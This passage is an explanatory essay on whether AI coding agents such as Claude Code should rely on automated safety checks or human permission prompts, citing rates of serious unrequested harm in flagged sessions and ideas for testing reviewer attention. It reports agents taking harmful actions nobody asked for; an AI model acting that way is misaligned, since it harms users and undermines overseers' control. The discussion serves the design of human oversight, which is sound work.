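There is a good case for replacing routine permission prompts, because people stop few dangerous commands and some respond to the prompts by turning off protection altogether. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. For those users, an automated check that misses some dangerous actions is a clear improvement over no check. Anthropic found serious unrequested harm in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode, though people may choose manual approval for riskier work. Auto mode is now the starting mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

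The case for keeping human approval concerns decisions that depend on something only a person knows, or that nobody can undo. An automated check can't enforce a rule the user never mentioned, and it can't take responsibility for a change to a payment system. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. In an earlier account, it acknowledged that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully checks every action.

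These arguments mostly concern different requests. A developer gains little from approving the fortieth command that runs the tests, but a good deal from deciding what the discount rule is and whose files the agent may delete, and from checking whether the finished change does what was agreed. Those approvals are only worthwhile if people still read the requests. Yu and colleagues suggest flagging reviewers who approve many changes in a row, but a long run of approvals may just mean that the code was good. A team could learn more by occasionally planting a faulty change, with a safeguard that prevents it from being merged, and counting how many reviewers catch it.
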